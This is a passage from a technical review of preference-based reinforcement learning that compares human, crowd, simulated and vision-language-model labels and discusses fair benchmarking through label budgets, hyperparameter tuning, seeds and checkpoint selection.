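Robot experiments can be smaller still. Luu and colleagues had one person label 5 pairs of clips of a robot arm lifting a banana and 10 pairs of it opening a drawer. With these labels alone, the arm lifted the banana in 5 of 10 attempts. With labels from a video model for 2,000 more pairs, the arm succeeded in 8 of 10. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time.

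### Asking for reasons

A preference label doesn't show why the labeller chose a clip. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, asked for the reason as well. In their simulator, a vehicle drives off-road past obstacles to a goal. Labellers compared two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, picked one, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". One network then learned from 350 labelled pairs to predict both the choice and the reasons.

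The agent trained on the task reward alone reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of test drives. With the learned reward added at a weight of 0.2, it succeeded in 77.5%. This comparison shows what human feedback adds when the agent already receives the task reward, so it isn't comparable with experiments that withhold that reward. It also introduces the preferences and the reasons together, so it can't separate their effects. Nayak and colleagues also trained versions without the reasons, and comparing against those shows what the reasons add. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, but an accuracy of 80% on 35 pairs would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, too large to detect a modest improvement.

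Even if the learner ignores labellers' reasons, they can reveal problems that the choices alone might not, such as labellers who keep ticking "shorter path" after being told to put safety first. For the Control Suite's walker, Yuan and colleagues went further and asked for a separate comparison on each of five traits: speed, stride, preference for one leg, torso height and how human the movement looks. Their learner can then combine the traits in different proportions without new labels.

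### When labellers want different things

Labellers can disagree because some of them make mistakes or because they want different behaviour. Kappa can't distinguish these cases, but it helps to show people some of the same pairs again a few days later with left and right swapped. If they mostly repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, they probably want different behaviour.

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, set out to learn from such crowds, but their labellers were programs. Each was a B-Pref teacher with its own settings for randomness, short memory, mistakes and ties. All used the same task reward, so they differed in their errors but not in their underlying preferences. The method suits this setting because it keeps the learned rewards in a narrow range, so that contradictory labels don't make them swing, and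 gives more weight to reward networks that are confident about an input. On tasks from the Control Suite and Meta-World, it brought PEBBLE's performance with the mixed crowd closer to its performance with an oracle.

For labellers who want different things, the 30 simulated users of the previous section are a better test.

### Showing two images to a vision-language model

Since about 2024, researchers have also taken labels from vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in text. Earlier work had language models compare written descriptions of two states. As Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL-VLM-F*, somebody has to produce these descriptions from the simulator's internal data, and it is hard to put the exact shape of a crumpled cloth into words. Their own method needs only camera images and one sentence stating the goal:

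1. Pick two images at random from the agent's experience.
2. Show both to the model with the goal, and ask it to describe each image and compare how well they achieve the goal.
3. Give the model its own written analysis and ask for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. Discard the pairs labelled −1 and train the reward network on the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss.

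The rest of the loop is the same as in PEBBLE. Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for all seven of their tasks, which include balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. Their policies did better than policies trained on direct scores, which were either numbers between 0 and 1 from the same kind of model or measures of similarity between the image and the goal text. They argue that direct scores are noisy and inconsistent.

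Each label takes two calls to the model, so 10,000 labels take 20,000 calls. Ties can also help train the reward network, as they probably did on B-Pref's quadruped, so discarding the −1 answers loses information.

A single image works for tasks where the result is visible, such as folding cloth, and Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption. It doesn't work well for movement, because one frame of a walker in mid-stride looks much the same whether the robot is speeding up or about to stop.

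### Ratings, rankings and a few human labels

Later methods try to get more information from each question. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to judging one item at a time, but with ratings, and reports that this uses the model's feedback more efficiently than comparisons do. Rating 100 images takes 100 questions and implies an order for every two images with different ratings, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950 questions. Images with the same rating remain unordered, however, and near the end of training most images may deserve the top rating.

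*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), from August 2026, has the model rank several images at once. It fits the reward with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the images, then the best of those left, and so on. For three images with learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

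$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}=0.665\times 0.731=0.49.$$

One ranking of six images orders 15 pairs, but if the model misreads one image, as many as five of those pairs can be wrong at once. It is also unclear whether the reward network should learn from whole rankings. LiRE's developers tried a loss that uses whole ranked lists, with simulated labels, but splitting the lists into pairs worked better on most tasks.

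Another approach combines automatic labels with a few more reliable ones. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), a network that measures how well an image matches the goal text provides the first labels. An oracle then labels selected pairs, and its answers are also used to correct the network. Papers that use such a method should report the number of labels from each source, since readers may otherwise compare its oracle labels with another method's total number of labels.

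Luu and colleagues' method doesn't need a text description of the goal. It starts from 10 labelled pairs of clips and uses a network trained on videos of everyday human activities to find which labelled clips an unlabelled clip resembles. If one clip in a new pair resembles the preferred clips and the other resembles the rejected ones, the method labels the first as preferred. It drops pairs without a clear winner. On four Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 31.0% with the 10 labels alone, 67.6% with the added labels and 71.0% with the true reward. When a simulated teacher labelled the additional pairs instead, the four results average 73.05%, although the paper reports an average of 80.1%. A run takes less than two hours, compared with about two days for a rival method that generates better behaviour from few labels.

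### How often the models are right

*VLM-AR3L* (July 2026) measures label accuracy directly. For each task, it uses 100 pairs of images with known answers, half favouring each side, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above 70% on every task, and GPT-4.1 nano scored lower on most. Some small open models did very well on particular tasks, but none was reliable across all of them. Phi-3.5 Vision, for example, reached 90% on both milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft. All the models tested are small or superseded, and a current one may well do better.

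With 100 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 78%, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. Any model will score well on pairs that contrast an open drawer with a closed one, but the pairs that need labels late in training show nearly identical images. Accuracy is therefore most informative when measured on pairs from the agent's own experience, ideally from both early and late in training.

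*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that some errors occur because a flat image from a fixed camera may not contain enough information to give the right answer. The question can also be ambiguous, for example when one image shows the gripper touching an object that is far from its goal and the other shows the object closer but no longer held. The paper's simulated teacher considers the object's position first, but a vision-language model could reasonably choose either image.

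To test how much label accuracy matters, the same work replaces the vision-language model with an oracle and reverses a set share of its labels. Higher accuracy led to faster learning, and below 50% accuracy the learned reward steered the agent away from the goal. The agent still learned the task even when every label was wrong, because the method adds the learned reward to a true reward that the agent receives on success, using potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best. With this design, a good final score is almost no evidence that the labels are accurate, so the evaluator has to look at the speed of learning.

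### What the score measures when the labeller is fallible

A low score suggests a problem with the learner when an oracle supplies the labels, but when a vision-language model supplies them, wrong labels may also be the cause. Scoring the learner on the hidden reward doesn't show which is responsible. Randomly reversing some of an oracle's labels reproduces only part of this problem, because the model's errors may also follow a pattern, such as occurring whenever the robot arm blocks the view of the object.

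Three runs of the same learner can separate these effects:

- with an oracle's labels;
- with an oracle whose labels are reversed at random until its accuracy matches the vision-language model's;
- with the vision-language model's own labels.

The difference in score between the two oracles is due to the error rate, and any further drop with the model's labels is due to its errors following a pattern. The three runs should use the same pairs and discard the same ones where possible. Otherwise, a model that labels every hard pair "no clear difference" would look more accurate than it is.

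A real application won't have the task reward needed to check accuracy this way, so people have to label a sample of pairs. The model's agreement with a person is most informative when compared with the agreement between two people on the same sample. If two people agree on 75% of the pairs and the model agrees with each of them on 74%, replacing the model will probably help little, and the experimenter should look at the instructions or the clips instead.

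## Do results with simulated labels hold for people?

Agents trained on people's labels usually score somewhat lower on the task reward than agents trained on a simulated teacher's labels. The gap is often small, and sometimes people's labels lead to the higher score. There is much less evidence on whether the method that scores highest with simulated labels also scores highest with people's labels.

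### A crowd and an oracle teach the walker

Metcalf and colleagues ran the most thorough test for online PbRL. They trained the Control Suite's walker to stand, walk and run, using the true reward, an oracle's labels or a crowd's labels. In each of ten labelling rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The reward network learned from 100 of the pairs with a usable label. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 300,000 answers.

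The table gives each agent's return as a share of the true-reward agent's return at the same point in training, averaged over ten runs. The first two rows come from a separate test, in which the agents trained for 20,000 steps after a single round of labels.

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
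| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Simulated | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

After one round, agents trained on human labels scored higher on all three tasks. The 1.01 doesn't mean the agent could run well, because the true-reward agent had also trained for only 30,000 steps. Over the full ten rounds, scores were almost the same with either source of labels until the last labels arrived at step 190,000. After that, the agents with simulated labels scored higher, especially on standing. The whole-run averages understate this gap because they include the earlier steps, when scores were close. For standing, the difference is 0.22 over the whole run but 0.35 after the last round.

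### Why people's labels fall behind later

In the first round the walker mostly flails. A person can see that one clip comes closer to standing up, or that neither does, and the crowd called some pairs equal. The oracle never did, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this is why the crowd's labels worked better at first. Later, both clips tend to show a capable walker. Small differences in posture or speed still change the task reward, but people may not see them, so their labels carry less information about how to improve further.

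The agreement figures only partly fit this explanation. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, so people agreed with each other most just before their agents fell behind. For walking and running, ties and firm preferences were about equally common in the last round, as one would expect if many clips looked alike. But for standing, which has the largest gap, the crowd moved steadily towards preferring one clip over the other.

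Another possible cause is that the labels stopped at step 190,000. People's labels may be good enough to steer an agent while new labels are still correcting it, but may leave more errors for it to exploit once the labels stop. Spreading the same 1,000 labels over the whole run would test this.

After the first round, the crowd and the oracle were judging clips from different agents, so the experiment also no longer isolates the effect of the labels. Some of the later gap may come from the difference in clips. To measure agreement, Metcalf and colleagues computed the oracle's label for every pair the crowd had labelled. Training a second reward network on those labels would have given a comparison on identical clips in every round.

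### Agreement between labels is a weak guide

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Mismatches include ties from the crowd as well as opposite preferences, because the oracle gave no ties. Running had the lowest match rate but also the smallest difference in score, 0.05, so two sources can disagree often and still train similar agents. Many of the disagreements probably concern pairs with nearly equal returns, where either answer does little harm. However, three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and no agent learns much about running in 30,000 steps.

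Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed with each other did not help either. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs and on the 100 with the lowest:

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

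People probably agree most when one clip is obviously better, and a reward network trained only on such pairs gets no examples of pairs that are hard to judge. With 173 usable pairs, the top and bottom hundred have 27 in common, so the table somewhat understates the difference between the two groups.

### Crowd labels on recorded behaviour

Offline experiments avoid the problem of diverging clips, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset. Yuan and colleagues trained policies on crowd labels and on an oracle's labels for 24 D4RL datasets, with three runs each. These are the average scores with IQL and a plain reward network:

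| Tasks | True reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Each task group scored between 0.5 and 4.1 points lower with the crowd's labels than with simulated ones, and the two larger losses each come mainly from one dataset. On the robot hand, nearly all of the loss comes from hammer-expert, where the score fell from 127.4 to 91.2 with a standard deviation of 62.3, so probably one of the three runs failed. In the ant mazes, one dataset fell from 49.2 to 22.0, which accounts for more than the group's entire loss.

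Crowd labels led to a higher average score than simulated labels in each of five Atari games. Three of the differences are much smaller than the spread between runs, but crowd labels led to 33.5 in Breakout, against 3.0 for simulated labels, and 11,302 in Q\*bert, against 8,171. The crowd was told to prefer the higher score in both games, so both kinds of label had the same aim. But many two-second clips probably contain no points, and a person can still judge such a clip by seeing, for example, whether the paddle is about to miss the ball.

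In three simulated driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with simulated labels and 70% with a task reward that Yuan and colleagues carefully designed. Most of the difference between crowd and simulated labels comes from the left-turn task, where the success rate was 70% with crowd labels and 52% with simulated labels.

### One dataset behind an average

Luu and colleagues also compared human and simulated labels, using their method of spreading a few labels to thousands of similar pairs. The human labels for the D4RL datasets came from *Preference Transformer*, and four people without a robotics background labelled the Meta-World clips. The last column shows the best score that IQL reached with zero, random or negated rewards.

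| Dataset | Simulated | Human | Difference | Best wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | +3.6 | 67.8 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | −6.9 | 47.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | −17.3 | 100.7 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 | +1.6 | 59.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 | −0.8 | 61.0 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 | −1.7 | 38.4 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 | −0.8 | 48.8 |

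The paper reports average scores of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human labels across seven datasets. Most of the gap comes from walker2d-medium-expert, which accounts for 17.3 of the net 22.3 points lost with human labels. Without that dataset, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9. An agent trained on zero rewards scored 100.7 on it, about ten points more than the agent trained with human labels, so a good score there hardly requires labels.

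The averages also combine D4RL scores (the first three rows) with Meta-World success rates (the last four). With human labels, the average D4RL score fell from 93.4 to 86.5, while the average Meta-World success rate fell only from 67.6 to 67.2.

Plate Slide and Sweep Into have the same simulated result, 57.6 with a standard deviation of 5.4, which looks like a copying error. The paper's main results confirm both means but give Sweep Into a standard deviation of 7.4, so only the 5.4 for Sweep Into is wrong. More importantly, the comparison leaves out hopper-medium-replay, the one dataset on which Luu and colleagues had found simulated labels inadequate.

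### Does the better method stay better?

A developer could still use simulated labels to choose between methods if human labels lowered every method's score by the same amount, but may choose the wrong one if some methods lose more than others. Few experiments can detect such differences because papers that include human labels usually test them only on the new method, as Metcalf and colleagues point out. Their own study also used a single algorithm, a variant of PEBBLE.

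An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) compared several methods using both human and simulated labels in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. With human labels, their method, DPPO, averaged 78.8 on six running datasets, while Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 when it trained the policy with IQL and 62.2 with CQL. With simulated labels from an oracle, the methods ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them changed: the IQL version performed much as before, and the CQL version dropped sharply.

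Kim and colleagues found something similar for reward networks. Their transformer did well with either kind of label, but two simpler networks did worse with human labels than with simulated ones on some of the easier tasks, such as running. With simulated labels alone, the transformer would still have come first, but by a smaller margin. The method's developers provided the human labels themselves, so the results don't show how it would do with labels from outsiders.

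In Yuan and colleagues' results, the order sometimes changes. The table gives average scores on the nine running datasets for a plain reward network and a transformer. It adds TD3BC, an offline algorithm that combines ordinary value learning with imitation of the recorded actions. (These averages are recalculated from the individual results and differ from the printed ones by at most 0.6.)

| Offline algorithm | Plain, simulated | Plain, crowd | Transformer, simulated | Transformer, crowd |
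|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.8 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| TD3BC | 74.9 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

TD3BC with a plain network ranks first of the six combinations with simulated labels but fifth with crowd labels. A developer using simulated labels to choose between the two networks for TD3BC would have picked the plain one, which scores 11.6 points higher than the other with those labels but 19.9 points lower with crowd labels.

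The three groups of tasks and three algorithms give nine such comparisons between the networks. The winner changes with the labeller in four of them, where the plain network wins with simulated labels and the transformer wins with crowd labels. Two of these changes involve margins of about two points or less. Even the large change for TD3BC is uncertain, because each result averages only three runs. On walker2d-medium-expert, for example, the plain network with crowd labels scored 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1. But a single failed run can't explain its drop on walker2d-medium, from 86.0 with simulated labels (standard deviation 1.5) to 26.3 with crowd labels (standard deviation 13.5).

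All four changes are in the direction that Kim and colleagues' results suggest. The transformer's ability to weight moments differently does little to help it predict an oracle's labels. If people judge clips by a few important moments, tests with an oracle will tend to understate the benefit of such a network.

### When people want something the score doesn't count

The task reward measures exactly what a simulated teacher wanted, but an agent taught by people may have learned something else. Suppose people prefer a cheetah that runs steadily at 5 metres per second to one that runs faster but stumbles. An agent that learned this preference perfectly would score about 500 out of a possible 1,000 points, which would look like poor learning.

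*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes such a conflict in a test with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The volunteers could see each segment's return above the clip and were encouraged to use it when they couldn't decide. Using the return makes human labels more like an oracle's on the pairs where people are unsure, so a test of whether human and oracle labels are interchangeable should hide it.

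Researchers disagree about what it means when human labels contradict the task reward. Yang and colleagues found that human labels for the pen-turning robot hand contradict the reward in 60% of pairs on one dataset and 55% on another, which they attribute to noise. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a person compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a drone flying a loop. Excluding ties, the labels agreed with a hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reward, which it considers unable to capture what an observer values. The policy trained on the human labels flew the loop both in simulation and on a real drone.

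The percentages alone can't show who is right, since careless labels and a different idea of good flying can both produce them. The scores for the robot hand can't show it either. DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1 with these labels, while An and colleagues' IQL agents scored 53.8 and 51.3 with the true reward. This gap doesn't establish that the labels were better than the reward, because the data include human demonstrations and imitation may account for much of DPPO's score. Yuan and colleagues' IQL agents also reached 78.5 and 83.4 with the true reward. A wrong-reward control for DPPO would show how much the labels contributed.

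Kim and colleagues justify scoring by the task reward by saying that their labellers were experts who knew the tasks. This is reasonable when developers label their own experiments, but not when the labels come from a crowd with its own idea of how a robot should walk. For Metcalf and colleagues' standing task, a natural check would be to show new people the final policies trained on human and simulated labels, without revealing which is which. The lower score of the policy trained on human labels would reflect a difference in aims if people preferred that policy, or poorer learning of the task if they preferred the other.

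### Two readings of the evidence

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated labellers to develop PbRL methods and test their components. Much of the evidence supports this conclusion. The walker's learning curves stayed close together while labels were arriving, crowd labels lowered IQL's scores by only a few points, and four of Luu and colleagues' seven results changed by less than two points. A developer can reasonably rely on an oracle to check whether the code works or whether removing a component breaks it.

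Kim and colleagues instead take the evidence as a warning that tests with simulated labels can be misleading, and they call for a new benchmark. Metcalf and colleagues also caution that conclusions about performance may not carry over to people, particularly late in training. The TD3BC results illustrate this concern, because which reward network looked better depended on the source of the labels.

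Simulated labels are therefore a sound tool for developing methods, but they are weak evidence that one method will work better for people than another, especially when the lead is small or the methods make different assumptions about how people judge. For offline methods, public human labels cover dozens of datasets, so comparing the two or three best methods on both kinds of label takes only computing time. Online, every run needs new labels, so a realistic minimum is to test the proposed method and its closest competitor with people on one task.

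## Running a fair comparison: label budgets, tuning, seeds and checkpoints

After choosing the tasks and the labeller, an experimenter must decide how many labels and how much tuning each method gets, how many times to run it, and which saved version of the policy to score. Any of these decisions can change which method comes first.

### Counting labels

Papers usually give the label budget as a number of comparisons, but methods can get very different amounts of training data from the same number. LiRE's ranked lists take several questions per segment but yield extra training pairs. SeqRank, an earlier method, compares each new segment with one it already has and builds much shorter lists. From the ratios that Choi and colleagues report, 500 answers give roughly the following:

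| Method | Answers | Distinct segments | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| SeqRank | 500 | 500 | 1,100 |
| LiRE | 500 | 240 | 5,700 |

LiRE's last figure follows from the length of its lists. Each list uses 100 answers, enough to sort about 47 segments. These segments form 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 pairs, or about 11 pairs per answer.

When a person gives the labels, the number of answers is the fairest measure. LiRE did better with 200 answers than a plain reward model did with 1,000 independent pairs. However, labelling for LiRE is harder to speed up by adding people. Independent questions can go to many people at once, but each LiRE question depends on the previous answer in the same list, so five lists can occupy at most five people at a time.

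More pairs can also mean more training. If two reward networks are each trained for 300 passes over their data, the one with 500 pairs processes 150,000 and the one with 5,700 pairs processes 1.7 million. Longer training clearly helped the plain model on Button Press Topdown, so it may account for part of the improvement that seems to come from derived pairs. Training both networks for the same number of updates would show whether it does.

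The number of distinct segments can matter even when the number of labels is fixed. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues gave FB-PbRL 2,000 labelled pairs of segments. In another, they built the 2,000 pairs from 400 segments, to match competing methods that use the true reward for 10,000 recorded steps. The average return over the 16 tasks was 701 in the main experiment and 668 with 400 segments.

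Testing with a single label budget can also give a misleading ranking. On the Sweep task, OPRL scored 94.1% with 500 labels and the plain reward model scored 79.8%, but with 1,000 labels OPRL scored 85.5% and the plain model 90.8%. Each result comes from six runs, so the reversal may be due to chance, but testing only one of these budgets would not have revealed it.

### Methods that choose their own questions

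Some methods select which pairs to have labelled. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward networks and uses each to estimate the value of every trajectory. It selects the pair for which two estimates disagree most about the difference in value. Suppose one estimate values trajectory A at 10 and B at 6, while another values them at 4 and 5. The first puts A ahead by 4 and the second puts B ahead by 1, so the pair scores 5. If the second had valued A at 4 and B at 0, both would put A ahead by 4. The pair would then score 0, because a label couldn't show which estimate is right.

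OPRIDE achieves strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten questions. It chooses which pairs to ask about, and it also reduces the weight of future rewards wherever its value estimates vary a lot. Comparing it with a method trained on ten random pairs therefore tests the choice of pairs and the training method together. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can train both learners on random pairs and again on the pairs that OPRIDE chose.

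A rule for choosing queries that works well for one learner may not suit another. When Choi and colleagues combined LiRE with OPRL's rule of asking for labels where reward networks disagree, results improved on Sweep Into and Lever Pull but got worse on Button Press Topdown. They suspect that the rule kept choosing similar segments that are hard to tell apart.

Yang and colleagues let OPRL and CLARIFY choose their own pairs in the FB-PbRL experiments, as those methods were designed to do. This is fair if the aim is to compare complete systems. In that case, all methods should draw on the same pool of equal-length segments, and every question should count towards the label budget, including those answered with a tie or a skip. The paper should also state how often the method must retrain before asking its next question, because a human labeller would have to wait each time.

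In online PbRL, the feedback schedule needs to match too. Two agents with 1,000 labels each don't have equal budgets if one receives all its labels in the first fifth of the run and the other receives them throughout. A fair comparison gives both agents the same feedback rounds at the same training steps, the same amount of exploration before the first round, and the same total number of steps.

### What 160,000 training runs show about tuning

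Every learning method has *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate or network size that the developer chooses. In September 2026, Omi, Bae and colleagues published the largest study of how hyperparameters affect comparisons, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. Half the datasets are Atari games and half are continuous-control tasks such as running robots, mazes and a robot hand. They come from Minari, the maintained successor to D4RL. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 settings.

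On 49 continuous-control datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies to ones trained with the original developers' code, using the published settings or the closest available. BCQ outperformed IQL with the published settings, but after tuning IQL was better on both the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) and the average shortfall from expert level. Tuning may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the tuned policies also used different code and the developers had chosen their settings for other versions of the data.

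A comparison within one code library isolates the effect of tuning better. Six algorithms with the library's default settings scored an interquartile mean of 0.47 on 25 environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average of the recorded data. Full tuning raised it to 0.93. The study also derived new defaults by taking the best tenth of settings on each of the other environments and using the median value of each hyperparameter. These defaults reached 0.70 without any tuning on the test environments.

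In continuous control, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so an experimenter can find a good setting for every method and still not know which method is best. On Atari, the ranking settled sooner, within about 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept improving. Tuning only the learning rate is also not enough. In continuous control, the most influential setting was the discount factor for BCQ and network size for the decision transformer.

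The choice of datasets mattered as well. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets at each of several sizes, and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

They searched these subsets and, for each of ACT, the decision transformer and BCQ, found a subset of 10 or 12 datasets on which that method won by a clear margin. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions, won overall in continuous control, but a simple imitation method that filters out the worse recordings won on Atari. Rankings also changed with the source of the data. The rankings for human, scripted and machine-learned recordings agreed less with each other than the rankings for random groups of datasets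 of the same sizes did, although some of these groups contain only four to eight datasets.

None of these policies learned from preference labels, so the exact percentages don't apply to PbRL. But offline PbRL is also sensitive to tuning, because most of its methods finish by running one of these algorithms, usually IQL. If a developer tunes IQL for a new reward model but leaves it at its published settings for rival methods, the new method may score higher only because of the tuning. The reward network also adds more settings to search.

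Many PbRL papers use fewer than ten tasks, which is fewer than the smallest subset in the table. Their tasks are often more alike than Minari's, which should make the ranking steadier within the set but less informative about other tasks. The winner changes easily when the leaders' scores are close, as they were in JumpStart. A lead of 40 points on most tasks is much less likely to be overturned than a lead of two points.

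### Tuning on the hidden reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is available, so the developer can try many settings and keep the one with the highest return. A PbRL developer who does this uses information that the method is supposed to lack. Testing 50 settings for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each uses five million values of the hidden reward, while the stated budget might be 500 labels.

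Tuning gives the method only a choice of setting, and a choice among 50 settings carries less information than six yes-or-no answers. But that information bears directly on the score the paper will report, and some tasks can be solved with very little information. In MountainCar, for example, only the sign of the reward matters, so a developer would solve the task without any labels by trying +1 and −1 per step and keeping the better agent.

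Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, give an example where such tuning did little harm. Their offline method, SARA, summarises all the preferred segments in one vector and rewards behaviour for resembling it. An earlier version also subtracted a term for resembling the rejected segments. They tuned the weights of both terms and dropped the subtracted one. On hopper-medium-replay, four combinations of weights scored between 83.9 and 84.7 on the task reward, so the choice hardly mattered there. They also trained SARA's network for 2,000 passes on one dataset, 10,000 on another and 4,000 on the rest. When a setting differs between datasets like this, readers need to know how it was chosen, because the choice could easily have been based on the hidden reward.

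Yang and colleagues set the weight of FB-PbRL's preference loss to 100 because this gave the highest and most stable returns. They tested the weights on tasks that included Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, which also appear in the main comparison. This probably gave FB-PbRL only a small advantage, since the method worked well over a wide range of weights, but tuning on tasks outside the comparison would have avoided it.

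The cleanest solution is to tune on separate tasks and then freeze the settings. JumpStart's derived defaults recovered about half the benefit of full tuning, which suggests that this can work reasonably well. Another option is to hold back some labels and keep the reward network that predicts them best. These labels count towards the budget, and a few dozen of them give only a rough measure of its accuracy. They also can't show which settings are best for training the policy. To choose those settings, the labeller can compare videos of a few finished policies, but these comparisons count as labels too.

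Some experimenters still tune on the hidden reward, as Li and colleagues did in their wrong-reward tests. This can show how well each method does with ideal settings, and it is fair if every method gets the same number of trials and the experimenters report that they tuned this way.

### How many runs, and what varies between them

Two runs with identical settings can produce very different policies because training involves random choices. Experimenters therefore repeat each run with several *seeds*, the numbers that initialise the random number generator. Choi and colleagues used six seeds, Yang and colleagues five, and Rajaram and colleagues eight.

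More seeds don't make up for poor tuning. In JumpStart, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It therefore makes sense to use computing time to find good settings first, then to run the chosen ones with more seeds.

In PbRL, researchers should rerun the whole pipeline for each seed, including choosing the pairs (unless the labels are fixed), training the reward network and training the policy. Rajaram and colleagues retrained SARA's network with each seed. Running IQL eight times on a single learned reward would hide the variation from learning the reward.

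The number after the ± sign needs an explanation as well. Rajaram and colleagues combine the variation between episodes of the same run with the variation between runs:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2+\sigma_{\text{across}}^2}.$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across episodes within a run, and run averages have a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation across all episodes from all runs is 20.6. A paper that reports only the variation between runs would give 5 for the same policies.

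They also tested whether SARA's lead over three rivals could be due to chance and got p-values below 0.01. For each rival, the test used 24 results from six datasets, each with four rates of label errors, and treated them as independent. Results from the same dataset are probably related, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. With one result per dataset, even a win on all six would give a p-value of 0.03.

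### Which saved policy counts

During training, the experimenter saves the policy at intervals and tests each saved version, called a *checkpoint*. Omi and colleagues score only the last checkpoint, over 100 episodes. Choi and colleagues average the scores of the last five. Other papers report the best checkpoint's score, which inflates the result because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually high partly by chance.

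Suppose a policy stops improving early, and its true score is 70 at every checkpoint. The measured scores vary because each test covers only a few episodes:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 62 | 75 | 68 | 81 | 66 | 70 |
| Run B | 77 | 64 | 72 | 59 | 73 | 69 |
| Run C | 69 | 71 | 83 | 64 | 60 | 74 |
| Average | 69.3 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 71.0 |

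The last checkpoint gives 71.0 and the average of the last three gives 68.4, both close to the true value. Taking the best checkpoint of each run gives 81, 77 and 83, which average 80.3. Averaging the runs first and then taking the best checkpoint gives 74.3, which is also too high, but by much less.

Rajaram and colleagues use a procedure from *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They test each policy on 10 episodes every five epochs and take a running mean of the latest eight tests. They then average this mean over the eight seeds and report the highest point of the resulting curve. They warn that earlier papers either don't explain their scoring or average each seed's best result, which can inflate the score. In the example, a running mean over three checkpoints peaks at 71.2.

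The inflation grows with the noise and with the number of checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best checkpoint's score in a single run is on average 18.7 points too high. Averaging scores over eight seeds before choosing the checkpoint reduces this to 6.6 points, and SARA's procedure reduces it to about 2 at most.

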